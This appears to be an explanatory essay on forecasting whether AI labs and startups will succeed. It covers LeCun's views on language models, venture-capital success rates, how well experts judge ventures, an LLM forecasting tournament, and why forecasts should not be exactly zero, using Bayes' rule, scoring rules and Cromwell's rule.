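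LeCun's statements differ in strength. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world, not from language models. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he accepted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere. In an interview reported on 30 November in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he made a narrower but absolute claim that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

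He supports this with a calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word and stored in about three bytes. That makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100, and it is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

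A small child has therefore seen about as much data as the largest models have read.

The calculation is correct, but it shows only that the two amounts are about equal, so a language model isn't short of data compared with a four-year-old. LeCun's argument therefore has to be that text is the wrong kind of data because it leaves out most of what people know about objects, space and cause. A standard reply is that people who are blind from birth receive almost none of the 115 terabytes and grow up just as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun could answer that they learn about the physical world through touch, movement and hearing, which a language model also lacks. Neither argument comes close to justifying a forecast of "never".

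The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against the panellists who thought language models incapable of original mathematics. They are weaker evidence against LeCun, who by October had listed mathematics among the things language models do well, although that was a month after the Navier–Stokes proof. Scoring him fairly requires finding what limits he claimed for language models before AI passed them. The proofs are harder to reconcile with the argument of Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, cited by IT之家 in LeCun's support, that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius.

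LeCun also has a commercial interest, since investors in AMI Labs are betting that he is right. But he gave up a senior job at Meta to pursue the idea, so he probably believes it.

#### What would settle it

LeCun's claim needs a definition of "human-level", and the panel's spring 2026 survey has a usable one for office work. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100, and if so expected it in 2050. LeCun would surely add a physical test, such as learning to drive an unfamiliar vehicle in about as many hours as a teenager.

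That gives three separate claims to score:

- **Text alone will never reach human level at office work.** A system trained only on text that met the panel's definition would refute this.
- **Text alone will never reach human level in the physical world.** The same kind of system would have to control a robot or a car and learn new tasks about as fast as a person.
- **Language models are a dead end.** A system that passed either test with a language model at its core would refute this, even if it had also trained on images and video. If language models stalled and a world model passed first, LeCun would be right.

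None of these has a deadline, so a listener would have to add one, such as 2050, the panel's median date.

The leading companies already train their models on images as well as text, so it is quite possible that nobody will ever build the system that would test the first two claims. If Anthropic or OpenAI reached human level with a model that had also learned from video, LeCun could fairly say that he had never ruled it out. An investor can therefore learn very little about those companies from his "never" about text, since they can add other data whenever it helps. His claim that language models are a dead end is the one that bears on their prospects, and the one he should be judged on.

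## How many ventures succeed, and whether experts can tell which will fail

Anthropic could make its investors rich even if LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, and a company whose technology works can still go bankrupt. Anyone who dismisses a company is therefore making a prediction about its business as well as its technology, and researchers have many years of records on how young businesses turn out.

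### How often startups succeed

The best records cover startups with venture capital, money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2008) traced 20,961 American companies, nearly all that received such money between 1987 and the autumn of 2008. By then, 2,010 had gone public, meaning their shares traded on a stock exchange, and other companies had bought 5,331, for a combined 35% of the total. Another 3,181 had certainly ended with nothing for their founders, and Hall and Woodward assumed the same of 3,904 that had raised no money for over five years. The outcomes of the remaining 6,535 were still undecided.

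The 35% figure includes many sales that were effectively closures. Under the usual contract, investors get their money back before the founders receive anything, so a founder can sell a company and receive nothing. Hall and Woodward estimate that 73% of founders got nothing for their shares. Only 1.8% received more than $100 million, and 0.035%, or about one in 2,900, received more than $1 billion. The version published in 2010 raised the estimated average payoff from $3.6 million to $5.8 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *The payoff and probability of obtaining venture capital* (2014), but the share of founders who got nothing hardly changed.

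Investors do somewhat better than founders. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) studied American startups that first received early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss to their investors, and 6% returned more than five times the money invested. Kerr and colleagues had to guess the final value of many companies that had quietly disappeared, but the results were similar across a wide range of guesses.

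The rate of success therefore depends heavily on what counts as success.

| What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|
| The investors did not lose money | 45% |
| The company went public or another company bought it | 35% |
| The founder got something for the shares | 27% |
| The company went public | 10% |
| The investors got more than five times their money back | 6% |
| The founder got more than $100 million | 1.8% |
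| The founder got more than $1 billion | 0.035% |

The first rate is more than a thousand times the last. Someone who says a typical funded startup has "no chance" is badly wrong if they mean it will lose its investors' money, but right if they mean it won't make its founder a billionaire.

None of these rows counts companies worth a billion dollars, but Hall and Woodward's figures allow a rough estimate. They note that when a founder receives $100 million to $200 million, the whole company is usually worth a few hundred million. At that ratio, a founder of a billion-dollar company would receive roughly $200 million to $500 million. About 0.6% of founders received more than $200 million and 0.12% more than $500 million, so perhaps one startup in 160 to one in 800 reached a billion dollars, in 2006 prices. The estimate is crude, partly because it counts founders rather than companies, and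 co-founders share the proceeds.

#### Stage and period

The rate also rises as a venture passes each hurdle. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, followed 652 business ideas that people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) brought to the university's free mentoring service between 2005 and 2012. Most did not yet have a company. By the summer of 2014, a founder had worked full time on 46.5% of the ideas, professional investors had funded 18.6%, and 22.4% had led to regular sales. Based on the study's figures, about 60% of the funded ventures reached regular sales, compared with 13% of the rest. Investors may have picked the better ventures, or their money may have helped the ventures reach sales.

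Early counts can overstate how many startups in a generation succeed. The companies that paid their founders most tended to do so within a few years, while failing companies took longer to close, and commercial databases often missed the closures. Hall and Woodward found that 35% of all the companies went public or were acquired. Counting only the companies with a confirmed ending would have doubled that share to 70%.

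Rates from one period may not apply to the next either. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) describes how, when testing a new business became cheaper, investors began giving a little money to many more startups and became more willing to abandon them. This can raise the share of startups that fail even if founders and ideas are no worse, so a failure rate from the 1990s is a doubtful guide to the 2010s and probably a worse one to the 2020s.

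### Why a few ventures earn most of the money

In the data that Kerr and colleagues used, the 6% of startups that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the money returned. On average, they returned about 16 times as much per startup as the rest. Founders' payoffs are even more lopsided, since the 1.8% of founders who received more than $100 million collected just over half of the total.

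Part of the reason is that an investor can't lose more than the stake, while the gain has no upper limit. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and had made more than $4 billion on it by 2005, or 320 times its money, enough to cover hundreds of complete losses of the same size.

Investors also widen the gap deliberately by investing in stages. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so an investor would lose $10 on average. If the project has a 10% chance of passing an early test, and a 10% chance of success once it passes, its overall chance of success is still 1%. But an investor who waits for the result spends the $110 only on projects with an expected value of $1,000, for an expected profit of $890. Since 10% of projects pass, the test is worth running at any price below $89.

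An investor can therefore agree with a critic that a startup has a 1% chance of success and still sensibly pay for the first step. If the startup passes the test, its chance rises to 10%, and anyone still forecasting 1% is wrong by a factor of ten.

### What happened to ventures that experts rated lowest

A base rate describes the average startup, but experts claim to know which ones are worse than average. Testing that claim requires a record of the ratings they gave before the outcomes were known, including those for ventures since forgotten.

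#### Inventions in Canada

The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, kept such a record. In 1995 it charged inventors about $185 to tell them whether their ideas were worth pursuing. An analyst, usually an engineer, spent five to seven hours scoring each idea on 37 points, such as likely profit, technical risk and legal protection, and then defended an overall grade before colleagues. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) matched the grades with inventors' answers in telephone surveys about whether they had ever sold the product. The counts of successes in the table are calculated from the percentages and totals in that paper.

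| Grade and advice | Ideas, 1989–93 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop it | 28 | 20 (71%) | 2 | 0 |
| B: may go ahead, but collect more data | 38 | 9 (24%) | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| C: go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 16 (20%) | 38 | 8 (21%) |
| D: doubtful, further work not recommended | 341 | 14 (4%) | 383 | 26 (7%) |
| E: stop | 70 | 1 (1%) | 6 | 0 |
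| All | 559 | 60 (11%) | 465 | 40 (9%) |

Grade E is the closest these studies come to a near-zero forecast by careful experts, and it did well. One of the 76 ideas graded E in the two periods reached the market. That is too few cases to prove that the true rate is near 1%, because one success in 76 is also compatible with a rate of about 6%. The grade probably worked because the analysts kept it for ideas with an obvious technical flaw that they thought nobody could fix.

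Grade D was vaguer and usually meant that similar products already existed. Ideas with this grade reached the market 4% of the time in the first period and 7% in the second, so taking "not recommended" to mean "no chance" would have been much too pessimistic.

In the first period the analysts were good at telling strong ideas from weak ones, scoring 0.81 for discrimination, where guessing scores 0.5. In the second period their score works out at about 0.60. They had become reluctant to give extreme grades and gave 83% of ideas a D, including 26 of the 40 that went on to reach the market. Yet if grades A to C count as predictions of success and D and E as predictions of failure, the share of correct predictions rose from 79% to 81%, because most ideas fail.

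The analysts' favourable forecasts were often wrong too. In the first period, 103 of the 148 ideas that they graded A, B or C never reached the market. Åstebro and Koehler estimated the probabilities implied by the analysts' judgments and found that they were generally too high, as well as too extreme. They blame the method, in which analysts compared each idea with a few similar ones from the files, judged it on its merits, and until 1997 received no figures on how many ideas succeeded overall.

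An idea also needed only some sales to count as reaching the market. Among the ideas that got there, the median return on the inventor's investment was 26% for grades A and B, −13% for C and −28.5% for D. So most inventors who ignored a D and sold something would still have done better to take the advice.

#### Business ideas at MIT

The Canadian inventors knew their grades, and a bad one could have persuaded some of them to give up, though Åstebro and Koehler cite an estimate that this effect was small. The problem is almost absent at the MIT mentoring service, because the founders never learned how the mentors had rated them.

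For each new idea, a staff member wrote a short, standard summary and sent it to all the active mentors, about 144 experienced entrepreneurs and executives on average. Each replied separately to say whether they wanted to work with the venture, and a typical idea interested six of them. Scott and colleagues rated each idea by the share of mentors who were interested. The average venture had a 22.4% chance of reaching regular sales, and the chance was 3.8 percentage points higher for a venture that interested about four more mentors than average. The link was also strong among the 303 ventures whose founders worked on them full time, so the mentors weren't just telling serious ventures from hobbies.

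The link between mentors' interest and success came entirely from the ideas that mentors liked. Scott and colleagues divided the ventures in each industry into fifths by the interest they attracted. The lowest three fifths were about equally likely to succeed, while success was more likely in the fourth fifth and more likely still in the top one. The mentors could pick out promising ventures, but they couldn't tell a mediocre one from a terrible one. A mentor who expresses interest in 5% of ventures isn't necessarily judging the other 95% hopeless, and the same is true of investors who don't reply to founders.

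The mentors' ratings predicted success in industries that rely on research, such as medical devices, energy and hardware, but did not reliably predict it for websites, apps and business software. Scott and colleagues suggest that a medical company is tied to its invention, while a software company can cheaply change what it sells, so experts may be judging an idea that the software company will soon drop. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures and reports the same difference between industries.

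In the research-based industries, mentors' interest predicted success when they came from other industries, but not when they came from the venture's own. But on average about 110 outsiders and only 30 insiders saw each summary, and a larger group gives a steadier average. The result is therefore stronger evidence for asking many people than against asking specialists.

#### Startups that investors had already chosen

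Professional investors can do much worse than this at judging the companies they fund. Kerr and colleagues obtained the records of a successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade, including the scores its partners gave each startup when they first invested. The correlation between the scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Startups that returned more than three times the money invested had received about the same scores as those that lost money. Kerr and colleagues also found a correlation below 0.1 for a group of "angels", wealthy people who invest their own money in young companies.

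This doesn't show that the partners couldn't recognise a bad startup, because the firm had already turned the worst ones away. Similarly, entrance exams predict grades poorly within a very selective university because it admits nobody with a low score. The MIT ratings also stopped predicting success when Scott and colleagues looked only at funded ventures.

So an expert's low opinion is most informative before investors have screened out any ventures. Once several good investors have put money into a company, a critic who says it will fail is making a kind of prediction that the firm's own partners get right barely more often than chance.

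### The Kickstarter tournament

All these ratings came from people, but *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared people with large language models on the same task. Both predicted which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money from the public on Kickstarter. They saw only an anonymous summary of each project, about 500 words long and prepared by an AI model. The study recorded all predictions while the projects were still raising money, before anyone knew the results.

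The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors with business-school training. Each manager compared three pairs of projects, and each investor ranked all 30 projects while on camera to prevent the use of AI. Each language model compared every pair of projects twice, with the order reversed the second time, for a total of 870 comparisons.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
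|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

Guessing would put half of the pairs in the right order. With only 30 projects, the model's lead over the best investor could be luck (the p-value was 0.063), but its lead over the managers almost certainly wasn't. Only models took part in a second test, on 26 other projects. They scored somewhat lower, but most of the strongest ones did well again. Averaging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, worse than using the model alone.

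The managers did much better at picking the projects that would raise the most, which matters most to an investor. Five of the 30 projects raised nearly 90% of all the money. The managers' top five choices raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's choices raised 50% as much. Most of the managers' mistakes were in ordering projects that raised little, and these would have cost an investor almost nothing.

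The tournament measured only how much money the projects raised within a few weeks, which doesn't show whether a company will survive or even deliver the product. The forecasters also ranked projects without giving probabilities, so a last-place ranking could mean a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance. The results show that language models can be good at discrimination, but not whether a model's "no chance" would be more trustworthy than a person's.

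### Mistakes that nobody sees

Investors who turn a startup down can make it more likely to fail, which makes their decision look correct. Suppose 1,000 startups would each have a 3% chance of success with funding and a 0.5% chance without it. An investor says they all have less than a 1% chance and turns them down, and nobody else funds them either. About five succeed, which seems to confirm the forecast. About 30 would have succeeded with funding, but the 25 that failed for lack of it can't be told apart from the other failures.

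The investor's forecast was right about startups without money but wrong about startups with it. The relevant figure is 0.5% for a founder deciding whether to carry on alone and 3% for another investor. An investor's record of refusals usually tests only their forecasts of whether a startup will succeed, not whether it would succeed if they funded it.

An investor's refusal can be seen to be a mistake mainly when someone else funds the company. Bessemer Venture Partners publishes an "anti-portfolio" of successful companies that it turned down. Kerr and colleagues retell its best-known entry, in which a friend invited the partner David Cowan to meet Google's two founders, who were renting her garage. Cowan reportedly asked how to leave the house "without going anywhere near your garage". Google was entering a crowded market that Yahoo and AltaVista dominated, and two other firms invested $25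 million in it. If they had also refused, Google might have remained a student project, and Cowan's refusal would have looked sensible.

Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures has written similarly about declining to invest in Airbnb in 2009. His firm admired the team but couldn't imagine air mattresses on living-room floors as the next hotel room. Such lists are useful because they record why investors refused. In both cases the company looked like a poor version of something that already existed, which is also why the Canadian analysts gave most of their Ds. But lists of famous mistakes can't show how often investors are wrong. Investors also decline without dismissing the company, because the price is too high or they know nothing about the industry.

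Many mistakes may stay hidden. Only 462 venture firms were active in the United States in 2010, and 1,001 companies received venture money for the first time that year. Kerr and colleagues argue that with so few people deciding, promising companies could easily go unfunded. But companies can also survive without venture capital. At MIT, 71 of the 144 ventures that reached regular sales did so without professional investors.

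Whether a rejected startup later found money elsewhere is a weak test of the rejection. Scott and colleagues point out that investors may share preferences, so one investor's approval could simply predict another's.

### One partner against the majority

Some venture firms have changed how they vote to miss fewer outliers. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) found in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* that at many prominent American firms, a single partner who champions a young startup is enough for the firm to invest, even if the other partners are less keen. The same firms require a majority or unanimous vote for later and larger investments. *Catching outliers*, the accepted version of the paper, reports that the firms say they use the single-champion rule to "catch outliers".

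Their explanation is that partners notice different sides of a startup, and the greatest successes tend to be superb in some ways and flawed in others. A majority vote favours startups that nobody objects to, which are rarely the outstanding ones.

To see when the rule is profitable, suppose a firm with five partners sees 1,000 startups, ten of which will be stars. Each partner, judging independently, likes a star 30% of the time and any other startup 2% of the time. Each investment costs $1 million, and startups that are not stars return nothing.

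| Rule | Stars funded | Others funded | Profit if a star returns $100 million | Profit if a star returns $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five must agree | 1.6 | 0.1 | $161 million | $6 million |
| One is enough | 8.3 | 95 | $728 million | −$62 million |

The firm should let one partner decide if a star is worth $100 million, even though about 92% of the investments will fail, but that rule would ruin the firm if a star is worth only $5 million. This fits how the firms vote, because a late investment costs more and has less room to grow.

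The example also shows that it can mean little when most experts are against a company. Under these assumptions, the typical star has one or two supporters out of five. The three or four partners who vote against it are good judges whose "no" is nearly always right, yet they would still turn away most of the stars. Real partners talk to one another and read the same news, so their votes are less independent than the example assumes. A listener needs to know whether the one supporter has seen something that the others haven't considered.

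### The reference class for an AI lab

A company that trains the most capable AI models could belong to any of several classes of venture, which succeed at very different rates. The first outcome considered here is becoming worth a billion dollars.

Startups with venture capital are the widest class with good data, and by the rough estimate above their chance is between 0.1% and 0.6%, with a middle figure of about 0.3%. The chance would almost certainly be lower if the class included startups that never found an investor.

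A narrower class is startups that have raised very large sums. Its rate follows from the wider one in the same way as the death rate of older Americans follows from that of all Americans:

rate in the narrow class = rate in the wide class × (share of successes in the narrow class ÷ share of all startups in the narrow class)

If 5% of startups raise very large sums, and these include 90% of the eventual billion-dollar companies, then the chance that a startup in this group becomes a billion-dollar company is 0.3% × 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 5.4%. The 5% and 90% are invented, but any plausible pair would make the chance many times higher than 0.3%.

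A billion-dollar valuation is a poor test of success for this class, however. A lab that sells a tenth of its shares for $500 million is valued at $5 billion before it has earned anything. A lab could also raise $10 billion and then sell itself for $4 billion, which would pass the test even though its investors would lose most of their money. A better test for heavily funded companies is whether investors eventually get back more than they put in. In the data from Kerr and colleagues, 45% of startups avoided a loss, but those startups had raised far less than AI labs do.

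The narrowest class is independent labs that have already built a model close to the best. Four clear examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and announced in March 2024 that its new model nearly matched OpenAI's best. Later that month, two of its three founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft. If success now means a value above $100 billion, which is a much harder test, OpenAI and Anthropic have succeeded and Inflection has not. xAI is debatable because Musk's own SpaceX took it over, so no outside buyer set the price. The success rate is therefore 50% or 75%, depending on whether xAI counts.

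| Reference class | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Startups with venture capital | Worth $1 billion | 0.1% to 0.6%, a rough estimate |
| Startups that raised very large sums | Worth $1 billion | About 5%, with invented shares |
| Independent labs with a model close to the best | Worth $100 billion | 50% or 75%, from four cases |

The base rate is more than a hundred times higher in the narrowest class than in the widest, even though the outcome is harder to achieve. But four cases are weak evidence, since two successes out of four are compatible with any true rate between about 7% and 93%. The four labs also grew up in the same boom, and I chose them knowing their outcomes, which tends to leave out labs that came close but have since been forgotten.

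The wider classes also fit badly because venture investors have mostly backed businesses that they could test cheaply. Kerr and colleagues describe how investors largely stopped funding biofuel and solar companies after losing money on them. These companies had to build large plants before anyone knew whether they could make a profit. An AI lab that must spend billions on computing has more in common with them than with a website, and the records contain few companies like it.

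A company's reference class also changes as the company does. When Musk dismissed Anthropic in September 2025, it already had one of the strongest models in the world, so it belonged in the narrowest class, where almost any plausible success rate is far above zero. Altman's three engineers with $10 million belonged in the widest class at best, and it was reasonable to put their chance of rivaling OpenAI well below 1%.

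OpenAI in December 2018 is harder to place in a reference class. It had respected researchers and interested investors, but not yet the money or models that would have put it in a narrower class. A base rate for such a company has to include the chance that it moves up a class, as OpenAI did within a year with Microsoft's money. If a company does move up, any earlier judgment that it had almost no chance should be reassessed.

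## Why a forecast should not be exactly zero

An expert who gave OpenAI a 1% chance of success in 2018 could raise that estimate when Microsoft invested, but under Bayes' rule an estimate of exactly 0% could never rise, because zero times anything is zero. Statisticians therefore recommend Cromwell's rule, which is to assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 only to matters of logic. Philosophers still disagree about whether the rule has exceptions.

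### Where the rule comes from

In July 1650 Oliver Cromwell led an English army into Scotland, whose church had sided with the son of the king executed in London the year before. On 3 August he wrote to the church's General Assembly, asking whether everything it said was "infallibly agreeable to the Word of God" and begging its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken". He didn't apply the advice to himself, since he wrote in the same letter that he was confident God would soon show everyone who was right.

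In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), the British statistician Dennis Lindley wanted to add a requirement to the theory of probability, which he named after Cromwell. If a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should have probability zero. Otherwise, a person could "fly in the face of all evidence" without breaking any rule. In *Making Decisions*, Lindley advised leaving a little probability, even if only one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, "an army of astronauts returning with samples" would not change your mind.

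Lindley's rule against probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 makes an exception for statements that logic can prove true or false. Someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of π can sensibly give a 10% chance that it is 7, but after an accurate calculation, the probability should be exactly 0 or 1. Similarly, an investor may give exactly 0 to a startup that promises to trisect any angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler, because mathematicians have proved this impossible. A startup selling a perpetual motion machine should get a tiny probability above 0, since the laws of physics rest on observation. Dismissals of AI companies are almost never based on a mathematical proof. Even a critic who offers one may have made a mistake in it or proved something about a method that the company will not use.

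### Why a zero cannot move

Written with probabilities instead of odds, Bayes' rule is:

new probability = old probability × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ overall chance of the evidence)

Under Bayes' rule, a claim with a probability of 0 stays at 0 after any evidence that had some chance of appearing. Evidence that could appear only if the claim were true had an overall chance of 0, so updating on it means dividing 0 by 0, which is undefined. An expert who gives a probability of exactly 0 to a lab ever leading a ranking therefore cannot use Bayes' rule to update that forecast if the lab does lead.

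The base-10 logarithm of the odds is 0 for an even chance, about −2 for a 1% chance, about −3 for 0.1%, and minus infinity for a probability of 0. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten adds 1 to this logarithm. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that no finite amount of evidence can move a probability to 0 or away from it. Bad news can lower a lab's chance from 1% to 0.1% and then to 0.01%, but never to 0. So an expert who says exactly 0 can't have reached it by weighing ordinary evidence, and must have started at 0 or rounded.

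### Three pieces of good news about a lab

A lab is a serious contender here if it will have one of the five best models within three years. Suppose a lab's new model comes close to the best on a test whose questions no developer has seen, several large companies choose the model after trying it beside rival products, and senior researchers leave a leading lab to join this one. If each of these events happens to half of future contenders and to 5% of other labs, each is ten times as probable for a serious contender. If the events are also independent within each group, together they multiply the odds that the lab is a serious contender by 1,000.

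| Starting probability | After one observation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two forecasters started with probabilities that differed by a factor of ten, but after six such observations both would be above 99.8%. The fourth would still be at 0 and would have to call all six a coincidence. Lindley thought this harmed science as well as the individual, because two people can't agree on an experiment to settle their dispute if one of them is already certain of the answer. The same is true of two investors arguing about a lab.

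Real observations are rarely independent. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if one piece of good news doesn't make the others more likely, both among future contenders and among the other labs. But large companies may choose the model because of its test score, and researchers may join because of the contracts. If the second and third observations are each only twice as common among contenders as among the other labs once the first is known, the combined ratio is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A forecast of 0.1% then rises to 3.8% instead of 50%, and a forecast of 1% rises to 29% instead of 91%.

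A single misleading source can do more damage. Suppose all three reports come from the lab itself, and 2% of labs that are not contenders exaggerate so much that they would report all three anyway. A contender achieves all three 12.5% of the time, and a lab that is not a contender appears to do so about 2% of the time. The ratio is therefore only about 6, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.6%. Further good news from the same lab would hardly raise that probability.

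#### Zeros hidden in an assumption

A forecaster can state a sensible probability for one event while giving zero probability to something that affects it. In one of Lindley's examples, a scientist watching a sequence of zeros and ones is sure that each digit is like the toss of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives a 50% chance that the next digit will be a one, having given no probability to the coin being biased. A second scientist who allows for bias soon learns to expect zeros. But if the sequence strictly alternates, the second scientist also keeps saying 50%, having given no probability to a digit depending on the one before.

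An analyst who is certain, rather than 90% sure, that AI companies need their own data centres will give a lab without them no chance of success and treat its good test scores as luck. Asking what would change the analyst's mind about data centres is a better way to find this kind of zero forecast than asking about the lab.

### What a zero costs in a score

If a dismissed venture succeeds, a forecast of 0 gets a Brier score of 1, barely worse than the 0.98 for a forecast of 1%, but its logarithmic score is infinite. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains the infinite score in two ways. If events are independent, adding a forecaster's logarithmic scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities they gave to what happened, so a single zero makes the probability of the whole record zero. The score also matches the results of a gambler with logarithmic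 utility, who cares about percentage changes in wealth. A gambler who always divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign loses everything the first time an outcome they gave zero probability occurs.

The Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast of zero only mildly, which can lead to odd rankings. *The problem with the Brier score* shows that it can favor a forecast of zero for something that happens "not infrequently". If an event happens 5% of the time, someone who always says 0 averages 0.0500, and someone who always says 11% averages 0.0511, which is worse. A forecast of 0 beats any forecast that is more than twice the true chance. A firm deciding whether to prepare for a rival would probably rather have the 11% forecast, though it is about twice the true chance, than be told that the event will never happen.

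Some statisticians think an infinite penalty is too harsh, and one typing mistake can indeed outweigh a thousand good forecasts. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) replies that other principles also discourage giving a possible event zero probability. One is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success next time as the number of past successes plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two. After 100 failures and no success, the estimate is 1 in 102.

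In practice, organisers avoid an infinite score by setting a limit. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test of AI forecasting agents, lets the agents state any probability but raises anything below 0.1% to 0.1% before taking the logarithm. If an evaluator raises only the probability given to the outcome that happened, a forecaster who says 0 gets a perfect score when the event doesn't happen and the same 6.9 as someone who said 0.1% when it does. Anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% then gets a better expected score by saying 0 than by giving their true estimate. Limiting the forecasts themselves, as Metaculus does, doesn't reward an exact zero.

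The right scoring rule depends on which mistakes do the most harm. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score for telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* prefers it for rare events with a large impact, such as a drought in Britain. The same reasoning applies to a firm that could lose its market to a rival it dismissed. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. An investor who passes on a startup loses only a chance to profit, and may care more about ranking the better half of the applicants than about whether the worst have a 1% or a 0.01% chance of success.

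The choice of scoring rule also affects how forecasters learn. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained language models on questions drawn from past news, each with a different score as the reward. The model trained on the Brier score had the best discrimination, and the one trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated. Dismissing a venture implies that its probability is close to zero as well as lower than that of other ventures, so a team that wants to trust its own low forecasts should probably practise with the logarithmic score.

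### Objections to the rule

#### Infinitely many possibilities

Philosophers use "regularity" for the requirement that every possibility get a positive probability. Most arguments against it involve infinity. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco, 2025) describes a lottery that picks one whole number, with every number equally likely. If each number had a one in a billion chance, the first two billion numbers would have a combined chance of 200%. Any other positive chance would also push the total above 100%, so it seems every number must have a chance of 0, even though one of them will win.

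The philosopher David Lewis, who defended regularity, answered such cases by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson replied with the example of a fair coin tossed for ever. Let x be the chance that every toss lands heads. The tosses from the second onwards also form an endless series, so the chance that they all land heads should be x too. But the whole series is all heads only if the first toss is heads as well, so its chance is x ÷ 2. Only 0 equals half of itself, so x must be 0 and not an infinitesimal. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, rejects the step that gives the two series the same probability, but others have defended that step.

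Hájek argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* that regularity also conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice. As Greco explains the problem, some imaginable gambles have an infinite expected value. If a person must give every one of them some chance of being on offer, then every option, including staying in bed, has an infinite or undefined value, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them.

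The argument that a forecast of zero can never change has an exception. Some theories of probability define how to update on evidence that itself had a probability of 0, and under those theories such evidence can raise a claim from 0 to any level (Easwaran 2014, *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*). The exception doesn't help someone who gave a lab no chance of success, unless they also gave its test scores and contracts a probability of 0.

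The dispute continues, and Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, uses a lottery over the whole numbers to show that four plausible claims about rational belief can't all be true. But a forecast about a company doesn't depend on how the dispute is settled. Lindley stated his rule for quantities with finitely many values, such as whether a lab has one of the five best models on a given date. For a quantity that can take any value, such as a company's exact revenue, he asked only that no range of values be ruled out. Endless coin tosses don't come up in venture capital, and Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that they don't come up in scientific practice either, although some other troublesome cases do.

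#### Zero as a figure of speech

People who say 0% usually mean that the chance is too small to matter. That is fine in conversation, but a bet shows the difference between a tiny chance and none. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) observes that someone who really gives an event a probability of 0 should be willing to give away a promise to pay £1 if it happens, even though they could lose money on the promise and can't gain any. Most experts would want to be paid for promising £1 million if a dismissed lab becomes the market leader. An expert who would make that promise for £2,000 is behaving as if the chance were 0.2% or less, which is a more useful forecast than 0.

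The shorthand causes trouble when somebody else uses the number, because a chance too small to matter to the speaker may matter to a listener with more at stake. Musk's "Not 1%" in his 2018 email about OpenAI made clear that his 0% did not mean 1%, but a 0% without that clarification could stand for 0.4% or for one in a billion. If it stood for 0.4%, the three independent observations above would raise it to 80%, but the speaker would need to remember the 0.4% to work that out.

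Small chances also add up. An investor who rounds each of 200 independent ventures' chances of success from 0.4% to 0 rules out any success, though the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%.

#### Replacing the prior

The most practical objection is that no formula binds people to their earlier forecasts. When Musk changed his mind about Anthropic, he seems to have dropped his old view and formed a new one.

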